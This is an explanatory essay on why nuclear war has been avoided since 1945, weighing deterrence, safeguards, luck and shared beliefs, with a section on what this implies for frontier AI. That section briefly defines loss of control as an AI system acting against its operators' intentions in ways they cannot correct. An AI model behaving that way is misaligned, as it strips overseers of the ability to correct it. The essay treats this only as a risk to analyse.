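# Deterrence, institutions, luck and shared beliefs: why nuclear war has been avoided, and what that implies for advanced AI

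## Four explanations for the absence of nuclear war since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945, when the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Nagasaki, three days after dropping one on Hiroshima. According to Nobel Prize (2024) teaching material, the two bombs killed about 120,000 people directly, and about as many died of burns and radiation sickness over the following months and years. States have since tested nuclear weapons, built tens of thousands of them and threatened one another with them.

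Many people who watched the early arms race expected nuclear war. In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. Thomas Schelling, an economist who had applied game theory to nuclear strategy, recalled in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), that nobody seemed to find the forecast extravagant. He left open whether the world owed the absence of nuclear war to achievement or to good fortune, and scholars still disagree.

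### From Hiroshima to nine nuclear-armed states

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. In 1949 a US intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest. The Soviet Union tested its first weapon a few months after the report, as Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, recounts in Asterisk.

During the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union moved on to thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, which get much of their energy from nuclear fusion and can be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, puts the American arsenal at about 7,000 weapons in 1958 and 20,000 in 1960, and the Soviet arsenal at about 200 in 1955 and roughly 1,000 in 1960. By the mid-1950s, British and French experts thought that ten to fifteen thermonuclear weapons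 would make normal life in their countries impossible.

The Cuban missile crisis took place in October 1962, after the Soviet Union secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" of the island on 22 October. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

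Relations improved in the years that followed, and détente, the easing of tension in the late 1960s and the 1970s, produced the first treaties limiting the two arsenals. The world total still reached about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and tension rose again early in that decade. The Cold War ended between 1989 and 1991, and the number of warheads fell sharply.

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them Russian or American. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on missiles at high alert. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year.

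### The four explanations

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. *Address by Secretary of State Haig* gave the official American version during the Cold War, that the risk of going to war must outweigh any possible benefit of aggression. The threat is strongest when a country has a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. When two rivals can each destroy the other with a second strike, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

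Institutional safeguards are the rules, organisations, devices and treaties meant to prevent misuse, accident or escalation, whoever is in charge. They include locks that stop an unauthorised person from arming a warhead and the direct line between Washington and Moscow. People who credit these safeguards with preventing nuclear war think they caught errors and slowed decisions that a frightened leader might have got wrong.

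Another explanation is luck. Its proponents argue that some close calls ended without catastrophe for reasons nobody had planned. With the same weapons, policies and leaders, a different officer on duty or a different fault in a machine could have led to a nuclear explosion.

The remaining explanation is that governments on all sides avoided nuclear war because they shared a belief that it would be ruinous. Many writers add the nuclear taboo, the norm that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable regardless of the risk of retaliation. Schelling thought these weapons are unique in large part because people perceive them as unique. The taboo covers even a nuclear bomb smaller than the largest conventional ones.

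These explanations overlap. Deterrence depends on a belief, since a leader who thought their country could bear a nuclear attack would have less reason to fear retaliation. A single event can also be evidence for several explanations. If an officer sees a warning of incoming missiles, judges it false and does not pass it on, one historian may credit the officer's training, another a horror of nuclear war, and a third the luck that this officer was on duty.

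### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

The claim that deterrence prevented nuclear war can mean that deterrence was necessary, so that a nuclear war would have happened without it. It can also mean that deterrence was sufficient, so that it would have prevented nuclear war regardless of safeguards, beliefs or luck. Or it can mean only that deterrence contributed by making nuclear war less likely.

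Some of these claims exclude one another. If deterrence was sufficient, nothing else, including luck, was necessary. It is therefore inconsistent to hold both that deterrence guaranteed peace and that the world avoided nuclear war in October 1962 only by luck. Claims about contributing causes are easier to combine and defend, because many factors may each have lowered the odds of war. Luck differs from the other explanations because calling it necessary means that deterrence, safeguards and beliefs together still left a real chance of war.

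The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* that deterrence cannot be the whole explanation, because nuclear-armed states have also refrained from using nuclear weapons against opponents who could not retaliate in kind. The United States held back in Vietnam and against Iraq in 1991, as did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Deterrence may still have been sufficient to prevent nuclear war between the superpowers.

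Tannenwald calls the taboo a necessary element in explaining the pattern of nuclear non-use, though she does not claim that it explains most of the pattern. She also writes, more cautiously, that without the taboo nuclear weapons *might* have been used more, and that the taboo made their use less likely. Her cases best support this more cautious claim, which treats the taboo as a contributing cause.

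People who have spent their careers on the subject often combine several explanations. Krepon (2019), who co-founded the Stimson Center, a security think tank in Washington, listed deterrence, diplomacy, arms control, a sense of human connectedness and "plain dumb luck", and wondered whether even all of these together were enough.

### Why one history cannot rank the causes

Researchers usually find out what a cause does by comparing cases that have it with cases that lack it, but nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear arsenals, or with the arsenals but without the taboo against using them. In *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, the historian Francis Gavin (2019) calls the attempt to explain something that never happened a "methodological nightmare". Even events that did happen are hard to explain. In an essay for the Cato Institute, Gavin points out that historians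 have read millions of pages of documents and still disagree about what caused the First World War.

The possible causes also occurred together. Tannenwald notes that during the years without nuclear war, the major powers also fought no conventional wars with each other, two superpowers dominated the world, and Europe was divided into accepted spheres of influence. The case for fear of retaliation would be easier to make if the superpowers had fought a large conventional war without using their nuclear weapons. They never did, so they may simply have lost interest in fighting each other. The political scientist John Mueller argues that major war had been going out of fashion in the industrialised world since the First World War, and that nuclear weapons were irrelevant to the change. If Mueller is right, all four explanations address a slightly wrong question, because what needs explaining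 is the absence of any major war, not just nuclear war.

Gavin also points out that nuclear weapons helped create some of the dangers that deterrence is credited with containing. The Cuban missile crisis could not have happened without them, so anyone who credits them with its peaceful end must also count the crisis against them.

The world could have gone eighty-one years without nuclear war because such a war was close to impossible, or because it was much more likely but was avoided by luck. Survival alone is weak evidence for one explanation over the other.

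Historians can break the period into smaller decisions, made during crises, false alarms, and wars against opponents without nuclear weapons. In many of these cases, the explanations predict different things about what leaders feared, discussed and did, and archives sometimes hold the reasons those leaders gave at the time. Such evidence can refute an extreme claim, such as the claim that fear of retaliation explains every case of restraint, but it cannot show what percentage of the restraint each explanation accounts for.

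### Three kinds of belief about risk

"Shared belief about risk" also covers several different beliefs. Rivals may agree or disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be and how likely one is. Each also has a view of what the other believes, which may be wrong. These distinctions matter because a government that is certain nuclear war would be ruinous might still strike first if it became convinced that its rival was about to attack.

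The early 1980s show how far these beliefs can diverge from one another. President Ronald Reagan and Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982, held similar views of how bad a nuclear war would be. Reagan said in April 1982, in an address published by the Reagan Library (1982), that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Andropov declared in 1983 that turning the contest of ideas into a military one would do too much harm to all mankind.

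Reagan and Andropov disagreed widely about how likely nuclear war was. In a November 1982 address (Reagan Library, 1982), Reagan said that the United States would never use its forces except in response to attack, and that a Soviet attack was exceedingly unlikely as long as the American deterrent stayed strong. In 1981, when Andropov still headed the KGB, the Soviet security service, he told officers that their main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The speech is among documents from the National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified records. In January 1983, Andropov warned a West German politician that the person at the nuclear button could be "a drunken American sergeant or a drug addict".

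Each side also misjudged what the other believed. Andropov told the leaders of allied states that Washington now held doctrines of "limited" nuclear war and thought it could survive and win a long one, the opposite of what Reagan was saying in public. American analysts, for their part, underestimated Soviet fears. In a May 1984 intelligence estimate, reproduced in Jones (2013), *The 1983 War Scare*, they concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Reagan was less sure, and wrote in his diary that June that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat". A presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and, in a report quoted by the National Security Archive, found little doubt that a NATO exercise in November 1983 had genuinely worried the Soviets. The board also found that the assessments given to Reagan had understated the risk.

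How frightened Soviet leaders were is still debatable. A senior strategist on the Soviet General Staff said later that his colleagues never felt an immediate threat of attack, and thought the KGB might have exaggerated. Andropov once told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, then added that he might be wrong. So Soviet leaders disagreed among themselves, as well as with American leaders, about how likely war was, but hardly anyone on either side disputed that a nuclear war would be a disaster.

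### Frontier AI and the nuclear comparison

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write, reason and program, and they increasingly carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction. People who worry that these models could cause a catastrophe usually have either misuse or loss of control in mind. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for example to break into the computers that run a power grid or to help design a biological weapon. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct, which can happen without any malicious person. The nuclear counterpart of misuse is a deliberate attack. Loss of control has no close nuclear counterpart, because a warhead can go off by accident but does not pursue goals.

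Militaries are also adopting AI in and around their nuclear forces, and Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is starting a project on agreements to reduce the resulting risks. This issue is separate from the question of whether whatever prevented nuclear war could also prevent a catastrophe from AI.

The implications for AI depend heavily on which explanation is right. If deterrence kept the peace, rival states might use threats to restrain each other's AI projects without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. If safeguards kept the peace, the urgent job is to build inspections and technical controls and find out what they should look for. If the peace depended on a shared belief that nuclear war would be ruinous, the prospects are worse, because that belief was grounded in what happened at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Robichaud's Asterisk essay compares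 AI to nuclear science in the 1930s, when the leading scientists could see a potential for harm but nobody knew what form it would take, and finds no consensus on which AI activities are unsafe. Rivals over AI may therefore disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be as well as how likely it is, which is a wider disagreement than the one between Reagan and Andropov. If luck played a large part, copying Cold War arrangements would mean copying something that could easily have failed.

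## The case for deterrence

In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but from then on must be to avert them. Later defenders of deterrence have mainly explained how nuclear forces could avert war. A country may be unable to protect its cities from nuclear weapons, but it can still ensure that an attacker would lose more than it gained.

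In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) distinguished deterrence from defence. Strong defences convince an attacker that the attack will fail, whereas a country that relies on deterrence concedes that the attack may succeed and threatens to punish it.

Another political scientist, Robert Jervis, explained in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* why the punishment changes what war can achieve. Britain and France came out of the Second World War worse off than they went in, but better off than if the Nazis had succeeded, so it made sense for them to fight. An all-out nuclear war would leave every country worse off than if it had made the concessions needed to avoid the war.

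### From first-strike temptation to mutual vulnerability

Two nuclear-armed rivals may both prefer peace and still attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) compared them to a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

Schelling built a model to test whether such fears reinforce one another. Each side scores 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it catches the other by surprise, −0.5 if the other catches it, and 0 if both attack. Each side also has a known chance of attacking anyway, through madness or by mistake. Each side does best to hold back while both chances are below 50 per cent, but once either passes 50 per cent, both sides attack. The two chances therefore do not magnify each other gradually. The tipping point is 1 minus the score for a successful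 surprise, so if that score were 0.9, any chance above 10 per cent would be enough to start a war that neither side wanted.

The solution is to reduce the advantage of a surprise attack. Schelling's example was a gunfight in the Old West, where the man who shoots first lives. If both men were sure of living long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would gain by shooting first. Nuclear rivals have the same assurance if each can launch a second strike after being attacked.

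In 1958 Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, disputed the common belief that two nuclear arsenals balance each other automatically. He wrote in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that the requirements for deterrence are stringent. A bomber that an enemy can destroy on the runway deters very little. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one.

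This reasoning implies that a treaty cutting both sides to low numbers could make a first strike easier. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each missile fired at its arsenal has an even chance of destroying one. Schelling calculated that an attacker would need slightly more than 200 missiles to prevent retaliation if the country started with 200, more than 800 if it started with 400, and more than 2,400 if it started with 800. The reasoning also implies that accurate missiles are more dangerous to peace than inaccurate ones, since a weapon that can only hit cities gives its owner no reason to shoot first. Schelling accepted that each side should therefore protect its weapons and leave its people exposed. When both sides do so, the result is called mutual assured destruction.

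Waltz thought this condition much easier to reach than Wohlstetter did. Nuclear weapons are small, and a country can hide or move them. An attacker would have to know how many there were, where each one was, and that none would move before the strike arrived. When American commanders considered bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, they promised to destroy 90 per cent but would not guarantee the rest.

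Waltz set three requirements for a deterrent force. Part of it must appear able to survive an attack. Its survival must not depend on firing early, in response to what may be a false alarm. No one must be able to set the weapons off by accident or without authority. Because of the last two requirements, deterrence depends on reliable organisations and equipment as well as on the enemy's fear.

### How small a chance of retaliation is enough

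Consider a government deciding whether to strike first. It gains G if its rival does not retaliate and loses L if its rival does, and it believes that the chance of retaliation is x. If leaving things alone is worth zero, striking pays only if

(1 − x)G > xL

which is the same as x < G/(G + L). With G = 10 and L = 1,000, the threshold is 10/1,010, or just under 1 per cent. At a 2 per cent chance of retaliation, the government would expect to gain 9.8 and lose 20, so it holds back.

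Waltz made the same argument without mathematics, writing that "uncertainty of response, not certainty, is required for deterrence". In the 1960s, US defense secretary Robert McNamara held that deterring the Soviet Union required the ability to destroy at least a fifth of its population and half of its industry. Waltz called such estimates absurdly high and asked what political aim would be worth losing even three provincial Russian cities, when no one could be sure that Moscow would survive.

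Deterrence can therefore work between rivals who disagree widely about how bad a war would be and how likely retaliation is, as long as both think retaliation is possible and would be very damaging. Suppose one government puts the loss from retaliation at 500 and the other at 10,000. With the same G of 10, their thresholds are about 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent. If the first thinks retaliation has a 5 per cent chance and the second thinks 95 per cent, both still hold back, because each estimate is above that government's threshold. This tolerance of disagreement is part of the appeal of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the projects.

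The calculation depends on G being much smaller than L. If a leader expected to gain as much from an unanswered strike as they would lose from retaliation, they would strike whenever the chance of retaliation was below 50 per cent.

It also assumes that waiting is safe. Suppose instead that the government thinks there is a chance, q, that its rival will attack anyway, and that being struck first would mean a loss of 1,000. With G = 10, L = 1,000 and a 5 per cent chance of retaliation, striking has an expected value of −40.5, and waiting has an expected value of −1,000q. Striking is therefore the better option once q passes about 4 per cent. If the chance of retaliation were 95 per cent, q would have to pass about 95 per cent before striking was better.

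A slight chance of retaliation is enough to stop a government that hopes to gain something, but it may not stop one that fears an attack. Survivable forces therefore matter even if Waltz is right that aggression takes little to deter. For the same reason, rivals can safely disagree about how terrible a war would be, but it is dangerous for them to disagree about whether one of them is about to start it, as Andropov and Reagan did in the early 1980s.

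### The threat that leaves something to chance

A threat to retaliate is hard to believe because retaliation would not bring back anyone killed in the first attack and might provoke a second. A threat to start a nuclear war over something smaller, such as access to West Berlin, is even harder to believe. Schelling thought that saying "we may respond" does not help, because the other side then knows the choice is still open and can guess what it will be.

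Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose two people are in a rowing boat, and one threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows. The other doesn't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, it might tip over even if he doesn't want it to, so the other has a reason to row. Similarly, a government can respond to a challenge by sending troops, raising an alert or starting a small war. Each step slightly raises the chance that a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread signal will bring on the large war that both sides want to avoid. A president who would never choose nuclear war might still accept a one-in-twenty risk of it, and that risk might make the other side back down.

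Schelling called this brinkmanship and described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper, where nobody knows exactly how far they can go before they slip. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth connects the idea with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. A driver who swerves alone loses, but both are safe if both swerve, and they crash if neither does. You win by convincing the other driver that you cannot or will not swerve, but if both drivers try this, they die.

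This kind of threat works because of the accident risk. A crisis that everyone knew to be under control would frighten nobody, so a government that relies on Schelling's threat has to create some real danger. Over repeated crises the danger adds up: if each carried a one-in-twenty chance of general war, ten would carry about a 40 per cent chance. Surviving the first few would not show that the odds were better than people had feared. Schelling compared that inference to deciding that Russian roulette is safe after playing it once.

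To the extent that the superpowers restrained each other in this way, deterrence and luck are not competing explanations. Leaders were cautious because war might really have broken out, and it was partly luck that it did not. Jervis doubted that much of the Cold War fitted this pattern. In 1988 he observed that the superpowers had not behaved like reckless teenagers. Both had made concessions to stay away from the brink of war, and they had gone more than twenty-five years without a severe crisis, unless one counts 1973. Waltz, borrowing from Brodie, held that governments facing awesome dangers behave "very carefully". On this view, the superpowers learned to avoid games of Chicken, and general fear of nuclear war was enough to keep the peace.

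### The stability-instability paradox and the fighting of May 2025

If both sides are confident that neither will let a war become nuclear, a small war looks safer and therefore more tempting. The political scientist Glenn Snyder set out this idea in 1965, and scholars call it the stability-instability paradox. Modern War Institute's *The Logics of Military Force* explains that nuclear weapons may prevent major conflict between two states that have them while increasing minor conflict. Snyder's reasoning conflicts with Schelling's view that a small war is frightening because it may grow.

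India and Pakistan offer the best recent test of deterrence. In 2019 India became the first nuclear-armed state to bomb the undisputed territory of another when it struck Pakistan, according to *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (Narang and Sagan, 2022). The fighting in 2025 went much further. On 22 April a terrorist attack at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, killed 26 people. India blamed Pakistan, and on 7 May it struck what it suspected were terrorist sites in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and Pakistani Punjab.

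Pakistan shot down four Indian jets, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, and sent drones to attack military bases in 15 places that night. The next day it fired missiles and drones at 36 locations, while India attacked Pakistani radars. India later hit the Nur Khan air base, which is just over a mile from the body that runs Pakistan's nuclear planning, according to a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reports that the fighting ended on 10 May after diplomacy led mainly by the United States.

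Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call the May 2025 conflict the worst direct violence between India and Pakistan since the Kargil War of 1999. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* calls it the most severe confrontation since 1971, when neither country had nuclear weapons.

The outcome fits the paradox. India and Pakistan fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones, and neither used a nuclear weapon. South Asian Voices describes their nuclear signalling as muted. According to BASIC, the two countries could step back in earlier crises because each trusted the other not to force it into a humiliating defeat or a nuclear exchange, and a shared fear of nuclear war supported that trust.

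However, the paradox would have fitted almost any outcome short of nuclear war. Waltz made a prediction that was easier to prove wrong, that rivals fight only where little is at stake and move with care near anything vital. In 2025 India bombed Punjab, the heartland of Pakistan's army and economy. The fighting stayed limited, but it escalated further than Waltz expected and further than in 2019, and American mediators helped to contain it.

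Neither government can know how far fighting could now escalate before it led to nuclear war. Christopher Clary, who wrote the Stimson Center study, told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the attack near its nuclear planners as more dangerous than India intended. He warned both sides against concluding that they can fight without the risk of nuclear war.

### Whether peace needed nuclear weapons

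In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, Mueller gives several reasons to think the major powers would have stayed at peace without nuclear weapons. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and nobody who had lived through it wanted another. The two countries able to start one, the United States and the Soviet Union, had both won the war and were broadly content with what they held. Soviet doctrine favoured revolution and subversion over invading strong states. Both sides believed a small war in Europe could easily become a long and ruinous one.

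Stalin had particular reason to fear such a war. During the Second World War the United States had sent the Soviet Union more than 400,000 trucks while also fighting Germany and Japan. The Red Army might have overrun Western Europe, but it could not have stopped American factories from supplying a long war to retake it. Mueller compares nuclear and conventional war to jumping from the fiftieth floor and the fifth. He argues that the higher jump is more terrifying, but anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying will avoid both.

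Jervis replied that the comparison hides what was new: a nuclear war could destroy both sides within hours. Most people in Germany and Japan survived the war their governments had started, and many later prospered. The Allies were not destroyed, so a country starting a conventional war can hope to be on the winning side. It can also hope to win quickly, as Germany did in 1940, or to make peace if its losses grow too heavy.

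Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 supports Jervis. American industry was already enormous, but Japan attacked anyway, hoping the United States would tire of fighting and settle. Mueller can answer that nobody after 1945 could make the same mistake about American power. That may be true of Stalin, but peace would then depend on each new generation of leaders judging a long war correctly, whereas leaders can make large errors about a nuclear war and still be deterred.

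Mueller's argument is also partly compatible with deterrence. A Soviet leader who held back for fear of American industrial capacity was deterred, though not by nuclear weapons. If Mueller is right, nuclear weapons were unnecessary, but fear of the consequences still helped prevent war.

### States that kept seeking an advantage

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press raise a different difficulty in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). If mutual vulnerability is enough to deter attack, states that have reached it should stop competing for nuclear superiority. Yet the superpowers kept improving their counterforce, meaning their ability to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it could use them. Lieber and Press conclude that leaders thought a rival might escape the stalemate, since better sensors and missiles could make a force that is safe today vulnerable.

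Jervis cites a secret White House memorandum of 1972 that defined sufficient forces as those that would leave the United States in discernibly better shape than the Soviet Union after a nuclear war. Governments still seek an advantage. Narang and Sagan write that the United States repeatedly refuses to accept mutual vulnerability with China and North Korea, and that Indian decision-makers have shown interest in counterforce against Pakistan. Perry World House reports that in August 2026 Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said he wanted limited options "that advantage us" for managing escalation.

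Jervis answered that officials who compared post-war recoveries had failed to ask whether the winner would regret having fought. Waltz thought the competition made no difference to deterrence, because no general could promise complete success. The threshold calculation partly supports Waltz. A planner who was 95 per cent sure of destroying every enemy weapon would still face a 5 per cent chance of retaliation, about five times the chance needed to deter in the example above.

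But that example also shows that it takes a much higher chance of retaliation to deter a government that fears being attacked. A country that sees its rival trying to locate its missiles has reason to fear an attack. It may scatter the missiles or get them ready to fire at short notice, and Wohlstetter had warned that both steps make an unintended war more likely. Lieber and Press have therefore shown that mutual vulnerability is neither automatic nor permanent, but not that fear of retaliation failed to restrain the superpowers while both were vulnerable.

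### Benefits now and costs later

In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) argues that the people who rely on deterrence benefit immediately, mainly from what many believe is a lower risk of conventional war. If nuclear war is unlikely in any one year, it will probably happen after they are dead, and most of the harm will fall on later generations. Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded good", a term the philosopher Stephen Gardiner had used for fossil fuels. Each generation may correctly judge that deterrence is worth the risk to itself, and so keep relying on it until a nuclear war happens.

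Rendall thinks the annual risk is closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 63 per cent. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) applies similar reasoning to Waltz's long debate with Scott Sagan, who expects accidents and organisational failures to defeat deterrence sooner or later. It describes the debate as unfair, since a single nuclear disaster would prove Sagan's point, whereas Waltz's view has to hold up in every crisis.

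One reply, which Rendall quotes from the political scientist Andrew Kydd, is that a catastrophic war that never happens does no harm. Rendall answers that such a war is nearly certain in the long run if nothing changes. That near-certainty depends on the annual risk staying above some fixed level. If the annual risk were 1 per cent today and halved every 25 years, the total chance of nuclear war over all future time would be about 39 per cent, which is appalling but far from certain.

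Rendall wants governments to buy time in this way until political or technical change makes nuclear weapons obsolete. But the threat of retaliation cannot reduce the risk by itself, because on Schelling's account a crisis frightens the other side only if it might really get out of control.

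## The case for institutional safeguards

Fear of retaliation may stop a leader from ordering a nuclear attack, but it can't stop a bomb from exploding in a plane crash or an officer from firing a missile without orders. Engineers, guards and the people who write procedures have to meet Waltz's condition that nobody can set off the weapons by accident or without authority. Rivals have also signed agreements meant to prevent misunderstandings, limit their arsenals and keep other countries from building the bomb. These precautions may have ruled out ways for a nuclear war to start that deterrence did not prevent.

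The best evidence that safeguards work comes from accidents. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) counts 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Bombers crashed and burned with bombs on board, and in 1980 a missile blew up in its silo in Arkansas with the warhead attached. None of these accidents caused even a partial nuclear explosion. Plummer and Greenwood both worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the arming and safety systems of American weapons.

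### Weapons that always work when ordered and never otherwise

Sandia designs its safety devices on the premise that nuclear weapons must always work when needed but never otherwise (Sandia Lab News, 2013). These demands conflict because each added lock or switch is another part that might fail when a president gives the order. Americans use the term "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control.

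At first the main precaution was to keep the nuclear material in a separate capsule, which a crew member usually put into the bomb during the flight. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) recounts several accidents in which the bomb's ordinary explosive blew up with no capsule present, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. But assembling a weapon takes time, and as fear of a surprise attack grew, the Air Force wanted bombers ready to leave at once. Sealed weapons, with the nuclear material built in, entered service in 1957.

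A sealed weapon needs protection against accidental detonation of its explosive. An implosion bomb sets off a shell of explosive at many points at once, which squeezes the nuclear material evenly. A crash or fire is more likely to set off the shell at a single point. A bomb is "one-point safe" if the resulting uneven blast scatters the material without a nuclear explosion. Designers began building weapons this way early in the sealed era, according to *nuclear safety* (2023), an essay on the technology blog computer.rip.

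Agreeing on an exact standard took longer. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an internal history by an engineer who spent three decades on weapon safety, reports that a 1963 requirement set the limit at a nuclear yield equal to four pounds of explosive. It later emerged that if an explosion started at one particular point on the shell, the chance of exceeding the limit could be about 1 in 1,000. The overall chance could still be calculated as 1 in a million by assuming that an accident had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting the explosion at that point. Stevens distrusts such calculations because they hide how errors in the separate estimates build up. In 1968 the requirement became a maximum chance of 1 in a million wherever the explosion starts.

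Two crashes tested one-point safety. In January 1966 a B-52 bomber collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosive in two of its four bombs detonated when they hit the ground. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland, and explosive in its bombs also detonated. Both accidents spread plutonium and led to long clean-ups, but the safety design worked as intended and neither produced a nuclear explosion.

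The two-person rule requires at least two people to be present for many kinds of work on nuclear weapons, so that nobody acting alone can make a dangerous mistake or tamper with a weapon. In missile silos, the crew must turn two keys set too far apart for one person to reach, according to *Two-man rule*, an entry on The President and the Bomb, a reference site about control of nuclear weapons. The rule is older than the silos, and mechanical locks enforced it on the vaults where the military once stored nuclear capsules, as computer.rip notes.

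A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code. According to the computer scientist Bellovin (2004), the original worry was America's own allies, though PALs can also stop terrorists, enemy troops or rogue soldiers. In December 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases and came back alarmed at how loosely the United States controlled the weapons it had assigned to allied forces. According to Stevens, Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who travelled with them, realised that a coded switch Sandia had invented to prevent accidents could serve as a lock. Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons supporting NATO on 6 June 1962. The first were mechanical combination locks with five digits. According to Bellovin, in *The Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography*, the latest use six- or twelve-digit codes and disable the warhead after too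 many wrong tries.

Many officers disliked the locks. Some military-led studies in 1961 concluded that guards and fences were enough, and the services insisted on changing the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link. Sandia kept the locks separate from the devices that prevent accidents because the two should operate at different times. A lock should open soon after a valid order arrives, so that the force is ready, while a safety switch should close the firing circuit as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target.

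### From one in a million to one in a billion

Until 1968, a typical requirement capped the chance of a premature nuclear explosion from a faulty part at 1 in a million, without specifying whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole arsenal. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, saw the difficulty. If the figure applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 of them, the total risk would be

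10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100

which no politician could defend. In March 1968 Walske set a limit of 1 in a billion for each weapon over its lifetime in normal conditions, which brings the total for 10,000 weapons down to 1 in 100,000. For accidents, the limit became 1 in a million per weapon per accident.

Nobody can confirm such a figure by testing. Wolfgang estimates that the tests would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the factories would ever make for the weapons. Engineers instead put two different safety devices in series and show that each fails no more than once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is at most 1 in a million.

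The safety switches of the 1950s could not meet this standard. Most were driven by motors that ran on the bomber's 28-volt supply, and a fire that burns off insulation can easily put 28 volts on the wrong terminal. Engineers had assumed that a fire would also melt the solder and break the circuit, which Plummer and Greenwood call expecting the accident to manufacture its own safety device. Crashes also resemble attacks, since a bomb cannot detect whether the crew released it or the aircraft broke up around it.

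Sandia responded by combining strong links with weak links. A strong link is a rugged mechanical switch set into a barrier around the parts that fire the weapon. It lets energy through only after receiving a particular pattern, often of 24 steps, which a damaged circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. Most strong links lock up after one wrong try. A weak link is a part the weapon needs to explode, such as a capacitor, made from materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. In a fuel fire, the capacitor is meant to fail before the strong link does, leaving the weapon inoperable. Accidents in the 1960s prompted Sandia to design the first strong links that decade, and it developed the first full generation in the early 1970s. The oldest weapons in the arsenal still had no strong links in 1998.

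The strong links therefore came too late to affect most of the 32 accidents, all but one of which had happened by the end of 1968. Accidents became rarer mainly because the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock immediately after the Thule crash. In the earlier years, removable capsules and one-point safety did more than strong links to prevent nuclear explosions.

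None of these devices restrains the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. The two-person rule and the codes ensure that an order is genuine, but they cannot prevent an order that is unwise or based on a false belief that an attack is under way.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general reason to distrust safeguards. The book grew out of his study of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Some systems are so complex that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. Some are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for people to step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. Backup devices may not help, because they make the system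 more complex and tempt people to take more risks.

Berkeley researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, came to a more hopeful view by studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work with very few disasters. They credited leaders who put safety first, plenty of backups, junior staff with the authority to act, constant training and a habit of learning from mistakes. Their explanation became known as high-reliability theory.

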